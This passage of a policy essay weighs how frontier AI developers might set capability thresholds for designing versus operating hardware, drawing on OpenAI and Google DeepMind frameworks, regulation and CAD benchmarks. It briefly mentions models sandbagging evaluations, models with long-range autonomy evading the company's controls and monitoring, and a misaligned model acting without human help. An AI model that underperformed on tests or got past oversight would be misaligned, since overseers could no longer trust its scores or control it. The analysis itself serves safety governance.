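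An AI could disrupt critical infrastructure without controlling many machines or having dexterous hands, because one control system can serve a city and its pumps and valves already respond to commands over a network. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* sets its shortest reporting deadline for serious and irreversible disruptions of this kind. A developer has two days to report one after learning that its model was involved, compared with five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

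Infrastructure is the better answer on scale, but it only partly supports a separate threshold on operation. An outsider must break into a water system to interfere with it, and developers already track the ability to do that. The Code mentions critical infrastructure under cyber offence. An operation threshold adds most where a model has legitimate access, for instance because a utility uses it to run the plant. The model would not need to break in, so a test of hacking ability would not measure the danger. The danger depends on whether the model understands the plant well enough to cause lasting damage, by mistake or on purpose, before the staff notice.

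Both replies also depend on facts outside the model. The harm a fleet could do depends on how many robots people have bought and who controls the updates, and the harm at a utility depends on what the staff have connected. The danger can grow tenfold while a model's operating ability stays constant, because ten times as many machines are running it. A developer with an operation threshold would therefore also need to monitor deployment.

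### One level or several

A developer who accepts this argument would still have to write the threshold, and "can operate machinery" covers many skills. A model that flies drones well may be very bad at folding laundry, and Berman and colleagues found that even on one robot, whether a model is judged able depends on the control interface.

Alt and colleagues supply much of the evidence for this difficulty, although they advocate work on physical AI. They write that robot models that combine vision, language and action still need adapting to each task and body. Models trained on large, varied robot datasets fail at unfamiliar manipulation tasks and perform worse with new objects, instructions and surroundings. They doubt that "robotics" is a single problem that anyone could solve, since acting in the world takes many kinds of physical and cognitive ability.

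Alt and colleagues also describe an exception, a model called π0.5 that performed well in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. They attribute this to its mixture of training data, 97.6% of which came from sources such as different robots, web images and hand-written labels for parts of tasks. With the right training, some skill evidently carries over from one robot body to another. The lack of a single scale for operating ability may therefore be partly due to the limits of current models, and it could fade.

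Until it does, a developer could set a level for each class of machine. In a related proposal for regulation, Perlo and colleagues want national bodies to require safety tests and certification before anyone deploys embodied AI. The requirements would depend on the system's abilities and on how sensitive its setting is. For example, they say a children's toy and an autonomous limousine should face different tests and thresholds. Each system would come with a document stating how its maker trained it, how it performed on safety benchmarks and where it is meant to operate, and the law could confine it to those places.

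Perlo and colleagues have finished products in mind, and a frontier developer often doesn't know which machines its customers will connect. But frontier developers can adapt the idea fairly easily. The levels in this table are invented examples of what such a threshold might look like.

| Class of machine | How harm could reach many people | Possible level |
|---|---|---|
| Home and warehouse robots | One update reaches the whole fleet | Does most unfamiliar chores in an unfamiliar building without help |
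| Drones and vehicles | One person directs a great many | Lets one untrained person supervise 50 machines on a changing task |
| Networked plant | One control system serves a city | Runs an unfamiliar plant for a week without an operator |
| Automated laboratories | A hazardous substance escapes | Completes and repairs a long procedure without a technician |

Separate levels also let a developer respond in proportion. If a model reached the level for drones, the developer could block its access to drone software and still let it sort parcels.

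The control interface needs a different solution, because testing every class through every interface would quickly become unmanageable. Four classes and four interfaces would already require sixteen sets of tests. A developer could instead test each class through the easiest interface a customer is likely to have. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* similarly requires evaluators to match the tools and integrations they expect a model to have in use. For a humanoid, this would usually mean giving the model a good robot policy to instruct.

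The results would go out of date, however. When another company publishes a better robot policy, every model that can instruct it becomes a better operator, including models released a year earlier. A developer would have to repeat the tests as such tools improved, even if its own model hadn't changed.

Classes of machine may not stay separate either. A toy and a limousine have fixed uses, but the generalist robots that Sinha and colleagues describe might cook a meal, repair a car and inspect infrastructure with the same body and model. A developer could assign such a robot to the strictest class whose work it can do. But as robots became more general, more of them would end up in the strictest class, and the levels would gradually merge into one.

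## The case for tracking both, together or separately

A threshold for design ability misses a model that can operate dangerous machines already on sale, and a threshold for operating ability misses a model that can design new ones for people to use. A developer could cover both cases by tracking both abilities. No published framework seems to do this for hardware, so this section reconstructs the argument, starting from OpenAI's thresholds for biology and cyberattacks, which already join two abilities with "or".

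### Two routes to "Critical"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI chooses these areas by five criteria. At the High level, it must have safeguards in place before it releases a model. At the Critical level, it must also have safeguards during development, and it commits to halting further development until it has specified those safeguards.

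This is the framework's second version, from April 2025. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, but its September assessments still used the existing wording. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties and repeats the same thresholds. It does not replace the older framework, which OpenAI (2026) still calls "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

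A model can reach the Critical level in biology in either of two ways. It can enable an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or it can make a new or "regulated" biological threat from start to finish without anyone's help, once someone gives it access to laboratory equipment.

The expert-help route tests design, because the expert already has a laboratory and the training to use it, and the model supplies the idea the expert lacked. The whole-cycle route tests whether the model can run the equipment and recover from failed steps without the expert. For hardware, the equivalent would be a model that fabricates a device by operating the machines in a workshop.

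The whole-cycle route is useful mainly because it covers regulated threats as well as novel ones. A regulated threat is already known, so a model might produce it from an existing description. The route can therefore catch a model that operates equipment well but designs badly. If it covered only novel threats, it would add very little, because a model that could develop one alone could almost certainly help an expert do so.

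A model can also reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity by either of two routes. One is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working programs that take advantage of them, called zero-day exploits, without human intervention. The other is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal. An exploit is a tool, so these routes roughly separate making a tool from using it. The parallel with hardware is loose because a finished exploit is ready to use, while a finished hardware design still has to be built.

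Neither cyber route counts a model that makes human attackers far more effective but still needs their guidance. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, raises this objection to the High cyber threshold, which refers to "automating" attacks or the discovery of flaws, because AI might give people a massive boost before it automates anything. The post also considers misuse relatively low-stakes when a developer can withdraw the model. That weakens the objection for models on the developer's own servers, but withdrawing a model does not remove a design that a user has already downloaded.

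A hardware threshold could borrow from both areas. For example, a model might cross it by enabling a team of engineers to develop a highly dangerous new device, or by carrying out a harmful task with available machines, given only a goal. Biology's whole-cycle wording would not be enough by itself, because that cycle ends once the product exists, and a machine still has to be operated. The governance framework comes closer, since its examples for the top biological tier include a model that can autonomously execute a full "design-acquisition-production-deployment pipeline".

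### Which route Astra took

OpenAI first faced a decision about a Critical threshold in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It described both routes to the threshold but did not say which one it could not rule out.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model had met the threshold, again without naming the route. But its plain-language summary suggests the exploit route. It describes Astra as able to find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, and does not mention planning or carrying out an attack.

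Most of the evidence concerns exploits too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the company's experts gave the model a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, but no ideas. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the build it had broken into lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found, within 12 hours, a way to gain full control of a well-defended operating system. It made these working exploits in a laboratory and did not have to use them against an organisation that was watching for intruders.

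Evidence for the attack route is more mixed. The security company Irregular tested Astra on ten long offensive scenarios, and the model solved nine at least once, succeeding in 59% of attempts on average. In shorter exercises, it evaded detection about half the time. But the attack route specifies hardened targets, and in separate tests on real software and hardware, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI therefore probably based its decision on the exploit route, though it has not confirmed this.

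OpenAI's threshold required either ability, so the evidence about exploits was enough to meet it. If the threshold had required both, the company might still have been waiting for better evidence of attacks when it released Astra. OpenAI then prepared for more than the danger it had demonstrated, adding safeguards against users developing exploits, users carrying out whole attacks, and the model taking unauthorised actions. This was sensible, because a person who gets a working exploit from the model can carry out the attack.

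An either-or rule also makes it harder to clear a model, because the developer has to show that both abilities are too weak. If the threshold required both abilities, showing that one is too weak would be enough. OpenAI sometimes makes clearing a model harder still by treating a threshold as crossed when it can't rule this out, even without direct evidence.

OpenAI's biological tests show how easily a developer can neglect one route. In September, OpenAI judged that Astra was still at the High level in biology because it fell short on all four tests for the Critical level. The card labels all four "novel design". They included tasks such as predicting how a change to a protein would affect its function, and none required the model to run a laboratory. Poor results on these tests are evidence against the expert-help route, and against the whole-cycle route for novel threats, but they reveal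 much less about whether a model connected to equipment could produce a known threat.

OpenAI seems to have noticed the gap. The September card lists laboratory automation among the bottlenecks that its outside experts helped define, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes an exploratory test of it. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) explains that Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow, using harmless organisms, the model could carry out alone. A simulation can't show that a model could handle real equipment, but it at least concerns the right ability. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), both GPT-6.2 models are rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, the same as Astra in September.

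### Three rules for two abilities

To compare the rules, let *D* be a model's score for design and *O* its score for operation, each between 0 and 1, and let *d* and *o* be the thresholds the developer has set for them. Let *E* be the share of attempts in which the whole job succeeds, from the goal to the finished task, and *e* the threshold for *E*.

- The disjunctive rule triggers if *D* ≥ *d* or *O* ≥ *o*.
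- The conjunctive rule triggers only if *D* ≥ *d* and *O* ≥ *o*.
- The whole-cycle rule triggers if *E* ≥ *e*.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the grower asks a model to design, build and operate a robot that inspects her tomatoes, and the model succeeds at these steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. If the steps are independent, it completes the whole job with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09. If the grower instead builds and operates the robot herself, using the model's design, and succeeds at each step with probability 0.95, the chance of success rises to 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.81.

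The table compares this model with two others. One is good at operation but poor at design, and the other is fairly good at everything. The developer has set *d* and *o* at 0.8 and *e* at 0.3.

| | Good designer | Good operator | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Fabrication | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Operation | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Whole job, model alone | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
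| Whole job, with a person's help | 0.81 (she builds and drives) | 0.9 (she buys a robot) | 0.75 (she buys a robot) |
| Disjunctive rule | Triggers | Triggers | Does not trigger |
| Conjunctive rule | Does not trigger | Does not trigger | Does not trigger |
| Whole-cycle rule, model alone | Does not trigger | Does not trigger | Triggers |
| Whole-cycle rule, with help | Triggers | Triggers | Triggers |

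The conjunctive rule misses all three models. It misses the good designer because it treats poor operation as a barrier, even though the grower can drive the robot herself. A whole-cycle test of the model alone has the same flaw. A developer who cares about misuse should therefore include people in the test, with the skills and equipment assumed in the threat model.

The disjunctive rule catches both specialists but misses the all-rounder, which scores below 0.8 at both design and operation but still completes the whole job half the time. This is the best reason to add a whole-cycle rule, but its level has to be low enough to catch such models. If the steps are independent, a model that falls short of both *d* and *o* completes the whole job with a probability below *d* × *o*, which is 0.64 here, so a whole-cycle level of 0.64 or more would catch no additional models.

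The 0.81 figure also overstates the model's contribution, because the grower might have succeeded without it. If her probability of designing the robot herself were 0.1, she would succeed about 9% of the time alone, and the model's uplift would be 72 percentage points. An engineer whose probability was 0.85 would succeed about 77% of the time alone and gain less than five points. A threshold on expert help therefore has to use tasks that experts usually fail by themselves.

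Real steps are unlikely to be independent. A model might choose a design that it finds easy to build and operate, or it might do well at every step on easy jobs and badly at every step on hard ones. With step probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the whole job could succeed between 0% and 20% of the time, depending on how the successes overlap. A developer who wants to know *E* has to measure it, because separate scores for design and operation don't show this overlap.

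Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. A model with a 9% chance of success on each attempt has about a 31% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts, and about a 61% chance in ten. In a closed loop, it would also learn from each failure. A whole-cycle rule should therefore specify how many attempts the model gets and how much they may cost.

### When requiring both makes sense

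A rule that requires both abilities suits a threat in which nobody helps the AI. A misaligned model that needed a new machine and had no human accomplice would have to design the machine, get it made and operate it. If the model could not do all three, its plan would fail.

A developer can combine this with the other cases by writing the threshold path by path, as Google DeepMind does with its critical capability levels. Any one path is enough for harm, but it requires every ability in its set. On one path, a person builds and operates the hardware, and the model only has to supply the design. On the most demanding path, the AI acts alone and needs every ability.

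If the threshold levels are the same for every path, the path that requires design, fabrication and operation together never triggers first, because a model that can do all three has already crossed the threshold for design. The combination can still be worth tracking, since it may call for different safeguards.

OpenAI uses a combination in roughly this way. It studies "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without human direction, but doesn't yet treat it as a tracked category. If a model has this ability and also reaches High or Critical in a tracked category, OpenAI plans to require a report on safeguards against misalignment, in addition to the ordinary safeguards. OpenAI also warns, in its entry for High cyber ability, that a model with both that ability and long-range autonomy might get past the company's own controls and monitoring.

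### Precedents in export control and aviation

Governments have long regulated the design, manufacture and use of equipment separately. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 states coordinate their export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Its controls on technology distinguish information for the "development" of listed goods (including design and prototype testing), their "production" (including manufacture and assembly) and their "use" (including operation and maintenance). An exporter may need a licence to send a foreign customer the drawings for a machine, even without shipping the machine.

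The American Export Administration Regulations define "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul *and* refurbishing. The Commerce Department interprets this to require all six, so a manual that covers only operation falls outside a control on "use" technology. When the department took over many less sensitive military items from 2013, it wrote their entries with "or", so information about any one of these activities could need a licence. A hardware threshold that required both design and operation would have the same loophole as the "and" definition, because it would miss a model that could help with only one of them.

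The analogy with export control fails because an exporter sends something specific to a known customer. An official can examine a set of drawings and match them to a listed machine. A general-purpose model can produce drawings for one user and control a robot for another, and its developer may know very little about either user. Nobody can permanently classify such a model as either development or use technology. The distinction is more useful for deciding which requests a model should refuse than for assessing how capable it is.

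Aviation has even more separate approvals. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration issues a type certificate for an aircraft's design, a production certificate to its manufacturer and an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft. The airline needs its own certificate, which comes with a list of the aircraft and kinds of flight it covers, and the pilots need licences.

An airline needs all of these approvals, so either a bad design or an incompetent operator is enough to ground a flight. A capability threshold likewise decides when a developer has to stop and take precautions. The airline precedent therefore supports a disjunctive rule, under which either ability alone crosses the threshold, rather than a conjunctive rule, which requires both.

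Aviation is a good precedent for assessing design and operation separately, but a poor guide to how to test them. Aviation regulators approve operators that show they are competent, so an airline has reason to show the inspector its best work. A threshold restricts competent models, so a developer may be better off if its model scores low, and a model might deliberately underperform, which OpenAI lists as a research concern under the name "sandbagging". A type certificate also covers a fixed design, and significant changes need new approval, whereas a customer can connect a model to a better robot policy in an afternoon and change what it is able to operate.

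### Does an either-or rule trigger too early?

One objection to a disjunctive rule is that it would burden models that pose little danger. A model that designs excellent gearboxes but can't drive a robot would need the same safeguards as one that can do both. Testing errors add to the problem. If the tests for design and operation each wrongly flag 10% of harmless models, and their errors are independent, the disjunctive rule flags 19% of harmless models, while the conjunctive rule flags 1%.

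False alarms can be expensive and disruptive. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, and it estimated that the new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. It also warned users that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

Missing a dangerous model is likely to do much more harm than flagging a safe one. Suppose a model can design a dangerous device, and a design test would detect this 80% of the time. The disjunctive rule would flag the model at least that often. The conjunctive rule would flag it only if it also passed the threshold for operation, and a model that is bad at operating hardware would pass that only through a test error.

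The complaint also assumes that crossing either threshold must have the same consequences. A developer can instead set a different response for each ability, as in this hypothetical scheme.

| What the model can do | Main concern | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Design only | Copies of dangerous drawings | Refuse detailed specifications for listed devices and watch for attempts to get them in pieces |
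| Operation only | One person directing many machines | Limit which machines the model may connect to, and how many, and keep a way to stop them |
| Both | A model that needs no accomplice | Apply both sets of limits, and add safeguards against the model acting on its own |
| Whole cycle without people | New devices made and used unsupervised | Delay release until tests show that the safeguards work |

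The maker of the gearbox model would then have to block only a short list of dangerous designs, and its customers could keep ordering gearboxes. A model that is excellent at operating robots but cannot design hardware could keep answering engineering questions, and its developer would restrict only its connections to machines.

OpenAI's treatment of Astra was graded to some extent. The company planned a general release but initially restricted the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity also did not change its rating in biology. Within cybersecurity, though, both routes lead to the same Critical rating and the same formal response. A hardware threshold would need to separate its responses more than OpenAI's does, because refusing to produce a drawing and disconnecting a robot are quite different.

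Grading works less well for securing the model's weights. Someone who steals them gets both the ability to design hardware and the ability to operate it, and can try to remove the refusals with further training. The developer therefore has to protect the weights to the standard that the more dangerous ability requires. That ability also sets the standard for publishing the weights, because once they are public the developer can no longer withhold designs from people while letting them use the model to operate hardware.

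## The case for measuring possible harm instead of either ability

To set a threshold on design, operation or both, a developer must first sort a model's abilities into kinds. The developer could instead estimate how much severe harm the model adds by any route. Google DeepMind and the Frontier Model Forum have described general versions of this approach. Neither applies it to hardware, so the hardware argument here is a reconstruction.

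Suppose harm can happen by several routes. For route *i*, let *q*ᵢ be the yearly probability of the harm without the model, *p*ᵢ the yearly probability with the model, and *h*ᵢ the number of people the harm would hurt. The harm the model adds is the sum over all routes of (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ) × *h*ᵢ.

In a hypothetical example, a model's help with design raises the yearly chance of an attack that injures 1,000 people from 1.0% to 1.2%, which adds two expected injuries a year. Its help with operating machines raises the chance of a different attack of the same size from 0.5% to 0.8%, which adds three. If the developer's limit is four, the total of five exceeds it, although neither kind of help does so alone. The total overstates the added harm if the same attackers would switch from one kind of attack to the other.

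This approach also avoids some awkward classification questions, such as whether control software counts as design or operation, because only the software's effect on total possible harm matters. The main difficulty is estimating the probabilities.

### Google DeepMind's misuse levels

Google DeepMind comes closest to this approach in version 3.1 of its framework, published in April 2026 and still the newest edition in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). Under this framework, a model reaches the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when it helps attackers with modest resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The added harm is assessed in a set of reference scenarios, which are particular attacks the company has chosen to analyse.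 The critical levels for cyberattacks and harmful manipulation also refer to additional expected harm at severe scale.

These levels don't specify which part of the work the model must help with. Google DeepMind describes the weapons and cyber risks as models assisting in the "development, preparation, and/or execution" of a threat or attack, so a model that only designs or only runs equipment could reach the level. OpenAI instead writes out separate routes. Most developers merge the stages in biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that published thresholds typically concern whether a model helps people with limited expertise to "obtain, produce, or deploy" a biological threat. In a hardware threshold, "obtain" would cover buying a robot.

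Google DeepMind measures harm in some areas, but its highest level for AI research is the ability to fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains that the company does not try to calculate the harm from automated research because the threats are abstract and have no historical data. Hardware is an intermediate case, because there are long records of industrial accidents but almost none of AI systems running large fleets of robots.

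The framework has four risk domains: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research combined with misalignment. It has no domain for robotics or physical action. Version 3.1 also introduced "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. So far these cover only the weapons domain and a model's ability to understand its situation and evade oversight. A first hardware level might fit best in this lower tier, since most accidents with a single robot would be far from severe. But the framework gives no figures for "significant" or "severe", so it is hard to tell where harm from a fleet of robots would fall.

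### Thresholds built from outcomes

The Frontier Model Forum calls a related approach an outcome-based threshold. A developer first lists the outcomes it considers intolerable, then writes scenarios in which someone uses a model to bring them about. Its assessors then test whether the model could "uniquely enable" a scenario and how much it would help.

The main reason to measure possible harm is that many dangerous abilities are also useful. A model that designs an excellent crop sprayer helps farmers far more often than attackers, but a threshold on design skill would still treat it as a warning sign. A threshold on possible harm focuses on the few uses that could end in catastrophe. Harm scenarios should also stay relevant longer than a list of skills, because a disaster is the same even if models find a new way to cause it.

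A measure of possible harm can also account for how a developer releases a model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta rates a model by the catastrophes it could enable in the planned setting, which might be a closed service, a limited release or published weights. A developer could extend this to hardware by counting the machines a model will be able to reach. Counting them would address a weakness of the operation threshold, which stays the same when the number of connected robots grows tenfold.

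Requiring a model to "uniquely" enable a scenario could exclude too much. If a funded group can already build a device in two years, and a model lets it finish in a month, a strict reader might conclude that the model enabled nothing unique. Such a change counts only if the developer specifies cost, time and the attackers' skill as part of the outcome.

The choice of baseline is also a problem. Suppose each new model adds 0.3 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster, and each developer's limit is one point. If every developer compares its model with those already on the market, none reaches the limit, even after ten releases have added three points. The Forum calls this "risk creep". The fourth model would cross the limit if developers used a fixed baseline. Google DeepMind measures misuse levels against a fixed baseline, a world without generative AI, but when deciding whether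 to release a model that has reached such a level, it may consider that similar models are already public.

The Forum's own June 2025 report gives some reason to doubt that outcome thresholds can replace ability thresholds altogether. In the report, a developer first uses an ability threshold to decide when to look closely at a model, then uses an "outcome-focused" threshold to help decide whether the model is safe enough to release with safeguards.

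### What an estimate of harm looks like

In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind called its estimates of harm from weapons scenarios "highly uncertain" because it lacked historical and empirical data. It used the estimates to indicate the rough size of the harm and to decide which scenarios deserved most attention.

The switch to expected harm nevertheless affected the results. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had set off the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about the same on another, but did not set off the alert under the revised framework. Google DeepMind said that the new version was better calibrated to real harm, and it kept the safeguards as a precaution. The new version may well be better calibrated, since a model can answer more questions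 without becoming more useful to an attacker. But a developer can also now clear a more capable model by revising its assumptions about the world, which outsiders will find difficult to check.

Google DeepMind used a more concrete method for cyberattacks. The company studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and divided each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final actions. Experts estimated what each phase had cost, and the company estimated how much of that phase AI could foreseeably automate. It used the results to interpret a model's scores on hacking tests.

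The same method would put design and operation on one scale. Take a hypothetical project in which design costs $50,000, fabrication $30,000 and operation $20,000. A model that halves the cost of design saves $25,000, while one that cuts the cost of operation by four-fifths saves only $16,000, although the second model is arguably better at its task. If the project used a robot that anyone can buy, the ranking would reverse. The method can't show how many extra attacks would follow if an attack became 25% cheaper, and the estimate of harm depends on that number.

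### OpenAI's five criteria

A developer that cares about harm also has to decide which risks deserve a threshold. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists five criteria: the risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A harm is net new if, without frontier AI, the same attackers could not cause it at the same scale and cost.

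The table applies the criteria to hardware. The verdicts are inferences, not OpenAI's own.

| Criterion | Hardware design | Robot operation |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Passes: a group gets a device it had no expert to design | Passes: one person misdirects a fleet |
| Measurable | Partly: software can check a design, but some designs that pass still fail when built | Partly: scores change with the robot and the control interface |
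| Severe | Passes for a few devices, most of them weapons that developers already track | Fails for today's robots, and could pass for large fleets or infrastructure |
| Net new | Passes where experts are scarce, fails where the device is on sale | Fails for one machine, passes for one person running hundreds |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Passes if the device does sudden or lasting damage, though building it takes time | Passes: a movement can injure someone at once |

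Severity is the hardest criterion for both abilities to meet. If 2,000 victims is the minimum for "thousands", one in five robots in a compromised fleet of 10,000 would have to gravely injure someone, compared with one in 500 in a fleet of a million. Robot operation could therefore begin to meet the severity criterion because makers sold more robots, without any improvement in the models.

The severe cases of hardware design overlap with existing risk domains. For example, a model that designs equipment for making a chemical weapon could already count under OpenAI's biological and chemical category. A policy without a hardware category would still miss conventional devices that could hurt thousands of people and that nobody sells, though there may be few of these.

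A forum post, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, criticizes the last criterion, arguing that it is the only technical reason the framework offers for leaving out persuasion. The post also raises the concern that developers will put off dealing with dangers that are not "yet" bad enough until it is too late. Automated hardware research poses a similarly slow danger, since a country could use it to build up a military lead over several years. OpenAI's criterion might exclude this danger unless the lead counted as irremediable.

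### Don't robots have safety rules already?

Someone who accepts the argument about harm could still object to any frontier threshold for robots, because engineers and regulators have dealt with dangerous machines for decades. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces how the safety standards for such machines developed. The older ones, including IEC 61508 for safety-related control systems and ISO 10218 for industrial robots, aim to prevent harm from random hardware failures and systematic software faults. Engineers analyze the possible hazards and assign each safety function one of four integrity levels. At the third level, a function in continuous use must fail dangerously less than once in ten million hours. ISO/TS 15066, for robots that work beside people, adds limits on force, pressure and energy based on what a human body can withstand.

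These are numerical thresholds on harm, which frontier developers have so far struggled to produce. They also apply whether a person, a conventional program or a language model is directing the robot.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which was adopted in 2023 and was due to apply from January 2027, puts much of the responsibility for safety on manufacturers, who must assess and reduce a machine's risks before they sell it. Some machines also need an outside assessment, including those whose safety functions rely on self-evolving machine learning. The usual emergency response is to cut a machine's power, but a two-legged humanoid robot falls over without power. The International Organization for Standardization has a separate project, ISO 25785-1, for robots that must balance actively.

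All this is a good reason to leave ordinary accidents to machine-safety rules, but it is a weaker answer to deliberate misuse. The Frontier Model Forum observes that risk management in industries such as aviation concentrates on unintentional failures, whereas frontier frameworks deal more with people who intend harm. A robot arm can stay within every force limit while mixing two chemicals that are dangerous together. Feng and colleagues add that a harmlessly worded instruction may still lead to a dangerous movement, and that attackers can feed false signals to a robot's sensors. They want developers to combine safety training with checks on each action and hardware that blocks unsafe commands.

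Product rules also do little to prevent misuse of a model's ability to design hardware. A manufacturer that wants to sell a robot in Europe will follow them, but someone who builds a weapon in a garage from a model's drawings won't.

Google DeepMind's terms for its robotics models rely partly on users' caution. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), a model card from July, describes a model that helps robots reason about space, time and physical tasks. The terms forbid safety-critical uses, such as healthcare and transportation, which protects against careless customers who read the terms but hardly at all against malicious ones. The company also reports better scores on following safety instructions and monitoring human safety. The card mentions no assessment under the *Frontier Safety Framework*, though for much of its detail it refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the underlying model.

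### Scenarios without machines

The strongest objection to a harm threshold is that nobody can measure future harm directly. Google DeepMind had to infer it from multiple-choice questions, written answers, hacking exercises and experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model. It acknowledged that such tests are often "highly uncertain proxies for actual harm", especially where people need practical skill that is hard to put into words. It also considered early results from a laboratory trial with novices. A developer that starts from harm therefore still has to test abilities, and it uses the scenarios to choose which ones.

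If every scenario concerns biology or hacking, a model's skill with machines may never be assessed. In October 2026, the misuse assessment in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had sections on the weapons domain, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, and none on robots. The rules for retesting could widen the gap. When Google DeepMind updates a model it has already released, it repeats the full assessment only if the model has gained abilities that could undermine the case for calling its risks acceptable. A large improvement in controlling robots might not trigger a full reassessment, because the original case included nothing about robots.

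Google DeepMind could reply that it can add scenarios. It says it is still looking for further domains, and it reviews the framework at least once a year. It has also expanded the framework before. Misalignment was an exploratory area with no explicit criteria for accepting the risk in November 2025, but by April 2026 it had a tracked level and a process for deciding whether to release a model.

Some scenarios involving machines wouldn't need a new domain. "Preparation" of a biological threat could include running an automated laboratory, and "execution" of a cyberattack could include controlling the pumps at a water plant. The company already aims to test models with the tools people are likely to add, so it could test a model connected to laboratory equipment.

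A fleet of delivery robots or a new conventional device would need its own domain. Google DeepMind could adapt its existing wording and set the level at uplift "in building or operating machinery" that adds expected harm at severe scale. The scenarios for that level would have to include at least one in which the model designs something nobody sells and one in which it runs machines anyone can buy. If either were missing, the threshold could overlook the same risks as a threshold on a single ability, and the gap would be harder to notice because the wording appears to cover both.

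The framework allows such additions but doesn't require them, and the company decides when a new domain is worth adding. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the new version as an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgment with "limited external accountability". For hardware, outsiders could at least check whether the published scenarios include a machine.

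## How well AI systems design hardware that works

Whichever threshold a developer chooses, it needs to know how well its models already design hardware, and whether a good score in computer tests means that the hardware would work. Most design benchmarks check the shape of a part, the movement of a simulated mechanism or the wiring of a circuit, without anyone building the design. Nehme and colleagues, however, built the robots that their agents had designed.

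### Parts with the right shape

Mechanical engineers mostly work in parametric computer-aided design (CAD), where a file stores a part as a series of steps and dimensions. If an engineer widens a bracket, its holes move to match. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) tested AI agents on 100 tasks in FreeCAD, an open-source CAD program. The agents had to build 30 parts from written descriptions, build another 30 and then produce a modified version of each, and reconstruct 40 from engineering drawings. One of the harder parts is a flat truss plate with 18 internal openings and 86 specified dimensions.

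Software grades each part in two ways. The geometry score, *g*, compares the part's volume, surface and proportions with those of a reference model. The specification score, *s*, starts at 1 and, on parts with at least ten dimensions, loses 0.1 for each one that is wrong or missing. The final score is the harmonic mean, 2*gs*/(*g* + *s*), which is low if either score is low. On a forked connector, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 got every dimension right, so *s* was 1, but the overall shape didn't match the reference model well and *g* was only 0.265. Its final score was 2 × 0.265 × 1 ÷ 1.265, or 0.42.

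On 24 September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code had the highest average score, 61%. It scored 85% on the engineering drawings, 22 points more than Opus 5. It scored only 40% on building a part and then modifying it, where the best system scored 44%. These averages include a lot of partial credit. On 85 of the 100 tasks, none of the 13 systems earned a perfect score.

Three in ten attempts scored zero, usually because the grader rejected the geometry in the file the agent delivered. Few of the zeros came from crashes or missing files.

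The grader is strict in some ways and lenient in others. Opus 5.5 got 74 of the truss plate's 86 dimensions right and scored zero, though an engineer might find a drawing that needs only twelve corrections useful. But a perfect score doesn't show that a workshop could make the part or that the part would bear a load, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't certify a part as ready to manufacture.

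### Mechanisms that move

A machine can jam even when its parts have perfect dimensions. In *Can It Actually Work?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can design mechanisms that work as intended in a physics simulator. Their benchmark, FunCADBench, covers 46 kinds of mechanism, from clamps and scissors to alarm clocks and coin sorters.

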